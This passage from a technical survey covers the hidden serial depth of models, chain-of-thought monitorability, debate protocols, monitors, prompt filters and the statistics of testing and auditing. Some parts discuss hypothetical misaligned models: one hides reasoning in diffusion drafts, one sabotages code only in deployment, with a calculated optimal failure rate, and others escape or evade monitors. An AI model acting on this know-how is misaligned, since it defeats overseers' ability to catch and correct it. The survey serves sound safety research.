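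Working out such a bound by hand can take several hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does it in seconds and overestimates by about 28%. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the program gave a bound of 4,096, against 11,268 for a Gemma 3 model that uses a similar amount of computation per token. They concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably reduce depth. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports later figures from the same program, with a bound of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for an ordinary version with more parameters. The details of a design seem to matter more than whether it is a mixture of experts.

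### Designs that bypass the text

Some designs let a model carry results forward without turning them into tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how the bound grows for several of these designs. Here L is the number of layers, D is the number of activations per token, T is the length of the text, and K is the number of hidden thoughts.

| Design | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
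| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent memory that people cannot read | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network updates a hidden state at every token, so its computation on a text of 100,000 tokens contains a path at least 100,000 steps long. In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its final activations back into the first layer as its next input, without choosing a token. Doing this a thousand times would increase the depth of a model like the smallest Gemma 3 from about 4,500 to about 4.5 million. If a model can store activations and retrieve them in later conversations, it can keep building on them for as long as people use it.

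These estimates assume that nobody can read the intermediate states, which isn't always true. DiffusionGemma, a Google model adapted from Gemma 4, uses text diffusion, which means it starts from a block of random tokens and repeatedly revises the whole block. Between revisions it passes on a draft of the text and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the likely tokens. People can read the draft directly, but they must translate the lists of numbers first.

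Engels and colleagues calculated the depth both ways in June 2026. If the intermediate states are unreadable, a path can run through all 48 revisions, and the bound on depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma model's. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the higher bound would be about a third as large in practice.

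To find out which figure to use, they restricted the lists of numbers so that each could represent only tokens with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science, so it didn't need the other information in the lists. Engels and colleagues then looked at the remaining tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. Even in the first revisions, more than 85% of these tokens matched a token in the final text at or near the same position, or resembled one in meaning.

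This is good evidence for the lower figure, but only for an overseer who reads the drafts as well as the answer. Engels and colleagues asked a model for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3 in a draft, used it to work out later terms, and replaced it in the finished text. They also warn that future models with other designs, or with much more training on whether their answers are right, could have less readable internal states.

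### A rule that developers can apply before training

The DiffusionGemma figures differ by a factor of 26 depending on which nodes count as interpretable. To decide whether a node is interpretable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that node alone, or considering whether training pushed the node towards human language. Both approaches require some judgement, and the first works only on a finished model.

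Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a more specific rule, which they had first outlined on a blog in September. Their work comes from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They count a node as "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce output there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
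- Developers have not since added new kinds of output, such as invented tokens or raw activations.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

The last condition rules out systems that only appear to reason in English. Someone could train a network to turn a model's activations into long passages of English and back, and insert it between steps of hidden reasoning. The text would only encode the activations. Sheffield and colleagues also exclude tokens if training treats them as adjustable numbers and passes corrections back through them, because this could gradually give the tokens private meanings.

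Developers know a model's architecture, training recipe and planned use before they train it, so they can settle these questions in advance. They could reject a design that is too deep before spending money on it. But the measure does not reflect most of what happens in later training. For example, the depth stays the same if training on difficult tasks turns the chain of thought into gibberish.

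The two teams disagree about some designs. Sheffield and colleagues count DiffusionGemma as deep because its lists of numbers are not rooted in natural language, and they doubt that methods for translating such lists will keep working on larger models. They also count a model as deep if it passes on a blend of several possible tokens, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues would treat these blends as readable.

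Sheffield and colleagues allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so multiplying two inputs by weights, adding the products and applying ReLU is one step instead of three. With this and other shortcuts, they calculate a depth of at most 1,954 for the smallest Gemma 3 model, less than half the earlier 4,490. Both figures are for the same model, so depths are comparable only if they are calculated the same way. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's depth.

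Across models with public weights, depth grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token, so a model needs about 16 times as many of these parameters to become twice as deep. At recent rates of growth in training, depth would double every three to four years. No public model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

Two of these models are unusually deep for their number of layers. Kimi-K3 uses a partly recurrent form of attention, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. About 12,200 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's depth comes from a long series of tiny adjustments to 16 numbers at a time. These adjustments involve nothing the model has learned and couldn't support hidden planning, so Sheffield and colleagues regard this result as a flaw in their definition.

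Depth became a public controversy in September 2026, when the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built "recurrent depth" into its new model, Astra. Such a model, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026), several critics worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

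Pachocki's statement rules out the thousandfold increases that latent reasoning could bring. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert his statement into a number. Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, an increase that would take several years at the usual pace.

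Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that repeated layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have the same effect. A stack of 60 layers that runs twice is about as deep as a stack of 120 that runs once. But Sheffield and colleagues note that in one variant, the loops share stored activations and the depth grows with every token.

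### What models solve without writing

A depth bound limits what a network could do with the best possible weights. It doesn't show what a real network has learned to do, so researchers also test models on tasks where they must answer without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, a forum post from September 2026, compares Astra with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 on 37 sets of such tasks. These are some of the scores:

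| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, even though each lookup depends on the one before. Its low scores on sudoku and KenKen, which often require long sequences of deductions, fit the depth argument. But it also solved only 24% of crossword clues, so depth can't be the only thing that limits it.

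The post also estimates time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes, with a wide margin of error. Astra's was hard to measure because the model got almost everything right on ten of the task sets. A direct calculation gave 2.5 hours, but that result depended heavily on a shortage of long tasks. The researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes. Their overall estimate for Astra is between 8 minutes and an hour.

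One commenter objected that nobody knows whether Astra would fail those imaginary tasks, so one can conclude only that its horizon is probably above 8 minutes. This seems right, since the upper end of the estimate comes largely from assuming that Astra would fail them. The improvement on the individual tasks doesn't depend on that assumption.

Astra may be deeper than GPT-5.5, so these results don't separate depth from learning. Other evidence suggests that models can improve a lot without becoming much deeper. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity (those better at predicting text) reason better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also helped. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also found a strong correlation between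 perplexity and the ability to reason without a chain of thought. Larger models tend to be both deeper and better at prediction, but depth has grown so slowly in public models that it probably explains only part of the improvement. A threat model that specifies only depth would leave out the other causes.

Depth also doesn't limit how much a model can compute in parallel. In another experiment with Astra, the researchers appended the numbers from 1 to 500 to each question. This filler contains no useful information and, in a standard transformer, adds almost nothing to the depth, but the model can do extra calculations at those positions. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, but on a test of strategic reasoning, a little filler made it perform worse.

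For parallel work, Sheffield and colleagues suggest a second measure, the total computation done by any group of AI models that communicate without readable text. A single forward pass of a large model already involves a lot of hidden computation, but many agents exchanging activations could involve far more.

How much this matters depends on how many dependent steps a model needs to do serious harm. Sheffield and colleagues think a model would need many to start an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company, or to plot to disempower humanity, because it would have to develop a strategy and keep revising it. Deciding to behave well during training may take far fewer; Carlsmith's toy calculation allowed ten steps.

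Readers of the Astra estimates disagreed on the same point. One thought that even four minutes of silent thought is enough for a model to consider escaping and pick harmless-looking first steps, and that it could do this any number of times. Another replied that 15 minutes to an hour is too little for long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if companies are reasonably competent. The depth argument partly supports the second reader. A standard transformer can do many short stretches of silent reasoning, but to build one on another it has to put the result in its text, openly or in some hidden form. Still, nobody has proved that any particular kind of sabotage needs a long chain of steps.

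### When the text is misleading

Even if a model has to write something down, the text helps an overseer only if it reflects the model's reasoning, which it often does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. In one task from the tests of Astra, Astra monitored another agent with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. It caught 54% of the bad behaviour when it saw only the agent's actions, and 99% when it could also read the agent's chain of thought.

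Experiments with hints support the idea that a model's written reasoning is informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Dhoot's *LLM CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires…* tested 11 models from six families, repeating an earlier study by Emmons and colleagues. When a hint gave away an answer, the models often followed it without saying so, even if it was wrong, but they wrote out the calculation when they needed one to use the hint. An overseer should therefore expect models to leave out easy steps, and more tasks become easy enough to do without written reasoning as models improve.

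Training can also change how openly a model writes out its reasoning. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* follows the open model OLMo-3 through four public stages of training and finds that the later stages change how faithful its chain of thought is, sometimes for the worse. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks for reward, and training on text from other models can each increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Neither would change the model's depth. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor in this way as they become more intelligent.

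## Checking a system that has more computation than its overseer

An overseer who can read everything a model writes may still be unable to check it. The model might produce a proof thousands of pages long, or a program that would take a team months to review. A threat model should therefore state how much more the system can compute than its overseer. Even if the gap is huge, the overseer may still be able to check the system's answers, because checking an answer sometimes takes far less work than finding it. Some checks work even against a system with unlimited computing power.

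### Checking a matrix product

Suppose an untrusted system multiplies two tables of numbers (matrices), A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and returns a table C that is supposed to be the product. The product has 10⁸ entries, and the ordinary method needs about 10,000 multiplications for each, so redoing the work would take about 10¹² steps. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper test in the 1970s:

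1. Toss a coin for each of 10,000 positions to make a random column r of 0s and 1s.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C if the two final columns differ.

Multiplying a table by a single column takes about 10⁸ steps, so one round of the test takes about 3 × 10⁸. If C is correct, the two final columns always match. If C is wrong, it has an error in some row i and column j. Suppose the overseer has tossed every coin except the j-th. Changing that coin from 0 to 1 shifts the difference between the two final columns, in row i, by the size of the error. The difference can therefore be zero for at most one of the two outcomes, so one round catches the error with probability at least 1/2. Twenty rounds with fresh coins take about 6 × 10⁹ steps, less than a hundredth of the original work, and miss an error with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, about one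 in a million.

The bound holds however much the system can compute, even if it searches for the error that is hardest to catch. But the system must not know the coins in advance. If it knows that the j-th coin will come up 0, it can put any numbers in column j of C and pass. The threat model for Freivalds' test therefore allows the adversary unlimited computation but no knowledge of the overseer's random choices.

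### Interactive proofs

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier can ask questions, often random ones. The verifier should accept a true statement when the prover is honest (completeness) and should almost always reject a false one, whatever the prover does (soundness). Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) distinguish two strengths of soundness in *How to Avoid Debate*. *Statistical* soundness holds against a cheating prover with unlimited computation, while *computational* soundness holds only against one that runs in polynomial time. Requiring only computational soundness can greatly reduce the work of checking.

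Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that a verifier running in polynomial time can use an interactive proof to check any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory. The problems these computations solve form the class PSPACE, and some might take exponentially long to solve directly. Shamir's honest prover may need unlimited computing power. In later *doubly-efficient* proofs, an honest prover can run in polynomial time, and the verifier does much less work than the prover.

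These methods require an exact mathematical description of the task, but much of what people want from AI depends on human judgement. For example, no formula determines whether a contract clause is fair. Theorists represent the human judge as an oracle, like the one that answers queries in a security game, but Shamir's theorem fails for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle.

If the final answer depends on every one of a million judgements, a verifier with only one prover has to check all of them. Chen and colleagues show that a single prover is enough if the computation is *robust*, meaning that changing a small fraction ε of the judgements would leave the final answer the same. The verifier can then check a sample whose size grows with 1/ε and, in their most efficient protocol for this case, does not grow with the total number of judgements. They think many tasks could be robust,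 since people make mistakes anyway and one can take the majority answer from several people.

### Debate

Another solution is to add a second AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two systems take turns making statements about a question, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. Developers train each system to win.

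Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and Bob disputes it. Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, so Bob points to that half and Alice divides it again. After 20 divisions they are arguing about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does 20 additions and one simple test instead of counting the primes.

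Irving and colleagues proved that a judge running in polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE by debate if both debaters play perfectly. Unlike Shamir's theorem, the result still holds when the computation queries human judgement as an oracle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how few bits the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every gate in a circuit, and Bob names one gate whose result does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's choice and three values, which takes log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or 43 bits for about a trillion gates.

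Both theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which makes a liar very strong but also provides an equally strong opponent who can expose any lie. Irving, Christiano and Amodei did not expect real systems to come close to this. They based their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show whether it is true in a given setting. In their own small experiment, two programs competed by revealing a few pixels of a picture to convince a weak image classifier which digit it showed. With six pixels, the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

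### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Experiments with people soon produced dishonest arguments that were hard to refute. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes debates about physics questions in which the dishonest side could build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither could say where the error was. This became known as the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

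An example is RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but it would have to factor the number to reliably identify the false claim in this round and every later one.

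The honest debater could instead present a proof that the quick test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply that this proof also contains a mistake it cannot locate. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument will hold up, and so will almost any step in the dishonest one. If one of a million steps is wrong, checking a thousand at random will miss it 99.9% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would work in practice, because judges could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they found no obvious feature distinguishing obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long, with many steps that all have to be right, and an expert may be confident for reasons that are hard to break into steps a layperson can check.

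The problem weakens debate's guarantees. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. He can count the primes below a million, but not the primes with up to 600 digits. If the honest debater has limited computation, one can essentially trust only conclusions that it could verify within that limit. In complexity theory, this shrinks the set of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly the problems whose answers have proofs of reasonable length that a randomised program can check. A dishonest debater doesn't need more computing power than its opponent, because it can quickly build an obfuscated argument whose flaw the opponent can't feasibly find.

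### Making honesty affordable

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest system can win in polynomial time, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computation. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of its work and the other points to a mistake. The judge checks only that step. An honest critic can find the mistake by repeating the steps one at a time, and an honest author can't lose, since every step is correct. For a task of T steps, the honest side does work proportional to T log T, only a little more than the task requires. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

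People often disagree, so another version of the protocol treats human judgement as random. Suppose a model is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and it leaves one out because the study's methods are flawed. The model has to state how likely a person is to agree about the flaw, say 75%. If the other model disputes that figure, the judge asks many people and compares their answers with it.

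This works well only if small shifts in people's opinions have little effect on the final result. A number K measures that effect. If no opinion shifts by more than one percentage point, the probability of a given final answer shifts by less than K points. The number of judgements grows with K² and doesn't depend on the length of the task, but it can still be large. The published formula is 192d² log 100, where d = 150K, which comes to about 20 million judgements when K = 1. The formula comes from a proof about growth rates, like those for asymptotic security in encryption, and a tuned protocol could presumably need far fewer judgements.

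A more basic limitation is that the honest system must write out a complete argument in steps that people could check. For a large piece of software, it would have to explain why every part works. This protocol is little help to a system that recognises good answers from experience but can't justify them step by step.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

In *prover-estimator debate*, the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw or write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two systems different jobs:

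1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and divides her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims being true.
3. Alice earns a reward if Bob's new probabilities don't fit his earlier estimate for the whole claim and she correctly predicts whether that estimate was too high or too low.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats with that one.
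5. In the last round, the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement on one small question.

Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither system can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. Alice therefore earns very little, even though Bob can't find the flaw.

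Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who keeps her from gaining much by lying, on average over many questions. Bob needs more computation than Alice. The extra work grows with q · 2^(3q), among other factors, where q is the number of subclaims per round. That expression equals 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so Alice can divide her argument into only a few parts in each round.

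An honest Alice can win against a Bob of any size, provided she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if an error probability of at most ε on each subclaim leads to an error probability of at most ρε on the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Reversing that majority requires overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument with ten subclaims that must all be true has a ρ of 10, however many studies support each one.

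The protocol can't distinguish a sound but unstable argument from an obfuscated one, so it rejects both. This makes the protocol less useful but doesn't make it easier to get a lie past Bob. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because a single wrong step ruins them. The paper suggests that debaters could support mathematical subclaims with machine-checked proofs instead.

Stability was hard to define correctly. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition was faulty, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the true answers, which would take exponential time to compute, so developers would have to hope that training finds him. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that the exponential-time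 procedure is probably unavoidable without further assumptions. It also describes every debate protocol so far as insufficient in at least some way.

The protocols make quite different assumptions about each side's computing power:

| Protocol | Honest side | Dishonest side | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's interactive proofs | Unlimited | Unlimited | Polynomial time, exactly defined tasks only |
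| Original debate | Unlimited | Unlimited | Polynomial time |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Slightly more than the task requires | Unlimited | A constant number of human judgements |
| Prover-estimator, dishonest prover | An estimator larger than the prover | Limited relative to the estimator | Polynomial time, one human judgement at the end |
| Prover-estimator, dishonest estimator | A prover that can answer every subclaim | Unlimited | The same |

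A safety claim based on prover-estimator debate would therefore have to include a limit on the prover's computation. Developers couldn't replace the prover with a much stronger model and keep the same estimator. Doubly-efficient debate has no such limit, but it covers only tasks for which the honest side can write out every step.

### A defence that may decline to answer

A monitor faces a related problem when the system it watches chooses what to show it. The monitor has learned from examples to label actions as safe or harmful, and the system may look for an action that the monitor will mislabel. If the monitor must label every action, the system only has to find one such action and repeat it.

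Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, avoid this by letting a classifier abstain. Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, notes from an MIT course, state the two conditions that such a defence has to meet, for some small δ:

- Completeness: on an ordinary input, the probability of abstaining is at most δ.
- Soundness: on an input the adversary chose, the classifier gives the right answer or abstains with probability at least 1 − δ.

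The 2020 defence applies these conditions to a whole batch of inputs. The defender trains a classifier h on labelled examples. The adversary then sees h, the training examples and the defence's code, and can replace any of the inputs in the batch. A program called Rejectron then searches the same class of allowed classifiers for one that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on many inputs in the batch. Rejectron abstains on the inputs where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier remains.

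The adversary's computing power doesn't matter, because the following argument holds however the adversary chose the inputs. The correct rule is one of the allowed classifiers, and it agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on many of the inputs still in the batch, the correct rule would disagree with h on all of those, and the search would continue. Rejectron also rarely abstains on ordinary inputs, because they come from the same source as the training examples, on which it never abstains.

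The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the allowed rules, which is the largest number of points that they can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10, a million training examples and a batch of a million inputs, the bound is about 2% both for errors on the batch and for abstentions on ordinary inputs, with 99% confidence. Large neural networks have VC dimensions so high that the bound gives no useful guarantee for them.

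The defence also assumes that the correct labels follow one of the allowed rules and that this rule doesn't change. It needs the whole batch at once, because an adversary can defeat any abstention rule that ignores the test inputs by repeating one input that the defence gets wrong. If the adversary replaces every input, the defence may abstain on all of them. Somebody would have to deal with the cases that a monitor of this kind declines, and a hostile system could produce a great many.

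### When more computation guarantees an attack

The abstaining defence needs no limit on the adversary, but it works only for simple classes of rules. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, asked what happens for classification tasks in general when one side has much more computing power than the other. They measure each side's power by the size of its circuit. If much smaller circuits can learn the task, then for any size S at least one of two things exists:

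- A *transferable attack*. An attacker of size about S, without seeing the defender's model, produces inputs that every defender much smaller than √S often gets wrong and can't distinguish from ordinary ones.
- An *adversarial defence*. A defender of size about S publishes a model and a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, and together they hold up against every attacker much smaller than √S.

If S is 10¹⁸ gates, the weaker side has well under a billion. The result isn't obvious, because the lack of a transferable attack means only that each attack fails against some defender, which may differ from attack to attack. The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game. In such a game, at least one side has a good random mixture of strategies, and a mixture of a few small circuits can approximate it.

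A simple transferable attack uses encryption. In an artificial task, each ordinary input contains a bit and an encrypted copy of it, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. A defender learns to read the unencrypted copy. The attacker then submits a random bit beside an encryption of another, independently chosen random bit. A defender that can't break the encryption can only guess the label, and can't distinguish this input from an ordinary one.

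The guarantees are weaker than you might expect from the words "attack" and "defence". With one choice of constants, the attack causes defenders to err on at least 21% of its inputs. The corresponding defence guarantees only that an attacker will either cause errors on at most 54% of its inputs or change the rate of flags by at least 0.1 percentage points.

The proof also requires each input to have a single right answer, because the defence treats a disagreement between two classifiers as a sign of error. Language models are mostly used for generative tasks, where many answers are acceptable. Gluch and colleagues constructed a generative task that has neither a transferable attack nor an adversarial defence when the gap is slightly less than quadratic. But a defender can withstand attacks on this task by doing extra computation after it sees the input. This is some support for letting monitors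 reason about each case instead of relying on a fixed model, although the task was constructed only for the proof. Nobody knows whether every generative task has at least one of the two, an attack or a defence, when the gap is quadratic.

### Filters that are much cheaper than the model

Developers often protect a large model with a smaller one that screens prompts. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that for some language models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from ordinary ones.

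According to the MIT lecture notes, the theorem states that for every honest model and every source of varied, ordinary prompts, there exist a second model and a source of harmful prompts designed for it that together defeat every filter that uses sufficiently little computation. The theorem doesn't show that the original model has this weakness.

The theorem rules out the claim that a filter that uses little computation can make any model safe, regardless of the model's internals. A developer who relies on such a filter needs some reason to think that the model isn't one of those for which the filter fails. Ordinary use won't provide that reason, because the second model almost always answers ordinary prompts exactly as the honest one would. This is a form of the backdoor problem. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with external filters alone and will need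 access to the model's internals.

The theorem doesn't cover a filter as powerful as the model. But Gluch and colleagues point out that someone who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would otherwise have to align the filter too.

The abstaining defence is consistent with this result because it assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class, that this class is simple enough to learn from a reasonable number of examples, and that the learner can search it. A fast filter may have no feasible way to learn which prompts make a particular model misbehave.

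The paper concedes that the model in its proof may be contrived, but argues that weaknesses that looked artificial in theory have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. In that case, a person looked for the weakness and exploited it. For a model to defeat its own filter, someone would have to build it that way or training would have to produce it. The theorem doesn't address whether training produces such worst-case models.

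## What can be proved by counting tests, attempts and audits

Developers who cannot prove that a model is safe usually test it and count the failures. Cryptographers mostly count the adversary's queries. Overseeing an AI system involves three counts: the tests the overseer runs, the harmful attempts the system makes, and the past actions the overseer audits. Each count supports a different conclusion, but people often confuse them.

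### Tests, attempts and audits

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and the overseer tests it on n independent, randomly chosen uses. It passes every test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, that is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least one test more than 95% of the time. So after n tests without a failure, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence that, approximately,

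p < 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

A failure rate of 0.1% still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the overseer would need about three million tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent. If all 3,000 tests are rewordings of one question, they may reveal little more than a single test would.

Harmful attempts need a different calculation. Let d be the probability that a monitor catches an attempt, and suppose this is the same for every attempt, whatever happened to the others. Over k attempts,

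Pr[the monitor catches at least one] = 1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

Pr[at least one gets past the monitor] = 1 − dᵏ

If the monitor catches 99% of attempts and the system makes 100, the monitor will almost certainly catch at least one, but the probability that at least one succeeds is about 0.63. If the overseer shuts the system down for good after the first catch, the system can succeed only if its first attempt gets past the monitor, which has a 1% chance of happening. A catch rate therefore doesn't determine the risk unless the threat model also states how many attempts the system gets and what happens after a catch. The calculations for 100 attempts don't hold if the monitor has a blind spot that the system can exploit repeatedly.

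In an audit, the overseer picks some of the system's past actions at random and examines them. With a 10% audit, the chance of picking any given bad action is 0.10. The chance of missing all of b bad actions is about 0.9ᵇ, so if there are twenty, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If the auditors recognise only half of the bad actions they examine, the chance of catching at least one falls to 0.64.

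The total number of actions doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the overseer audits 100,000 of a million actions and finds nothing wrong. By the 3/n rule, the rate of bad actions is probably below 0.003%, or about 30 in the whole million. But if the system took only one bad action, and it was catastrophic, the audit had a 90% chance of missing it.

Audits have an advantage over tests if the overseer chooses which actions to check after the system has taken them. The system then cannot predict which ones will be checked, just as a cheating system in Freivalds' test cannot predict the coin tosses. But by the time of the audit, the harm may already have happened.

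### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Running n ordinary tests gives almost no information about failure rates far below 1/n. As Wu and Hilton note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the observed failure rate will almost always be zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They studied how to estimate such probabilities efficiently in a simple case, the chance that a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token.

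One way to estimate the token's probability is to search for inputs that produce it and then correct for having searched. Another is to extrapolate from the model's activations on ordinary inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) added a method that divides a rare event into a series of more likely ones. For example, one could take a set of activations, keep the tenth that come closest to producing the token, make varied copies of those, and repeat. If it takes nine rounds to reach activations that produce the token, the estimate is (1/10)⁹, or one in a billion.

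Parulekar and Liu compared these methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Searching for inputs often found none that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. The new method often did better than the older activation method when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. The older method tends to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were treated as much worse, as they would be in an audit for catastrophic failures.

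A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a thousand tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the probability that full-sized Anthropic models would give a harmful answer to each test query, and studied how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Their forecasting rule multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor for each tenfold increase in queries. If the highest probability is 0.1% among 100 queries and 1% among 1,000, its base-10 logarithm goes from −3 to −2. The factor is then two-thirds, and the forecast is about 5% for 10,000 queries and 13% for 100,000.

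When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is a big improvement on counting failures, but it also assumes that the queries in testing and deployment come from the same source.

### When the adversary chooses where to fail

A strategic adversary can violate this assumption by behaving well in tests and saving its failures for real use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and will use it 10,000 times if it passes them all. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code in a random 1% of tasks, it would pass every test with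 probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so an assistant that passed would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being misaligned.

But a misaligned assistant need not fail at a constant rate. If it can recognise tests, it can pass all 1,000 and then write insecure code in all 10,000 real tasks. More tests that it can recognise would not rule this out.

If the assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks, it has to use the same failure rate p in both. If its only goal is to sabotage as many real tasks as possible, its best choice is p = 1/1001, which maximises p × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, the failure rate multiplied by the chance of passing. It then passes about 37% of the time and, when it passes, sabotages about ten real tasks. With 2,000 tests, it would halve its failure rate, still pass about 37% of the time and sabotage about five tasks. Extra tests would therefore limit the damage but would not make the company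 more likely to catch the assistant.

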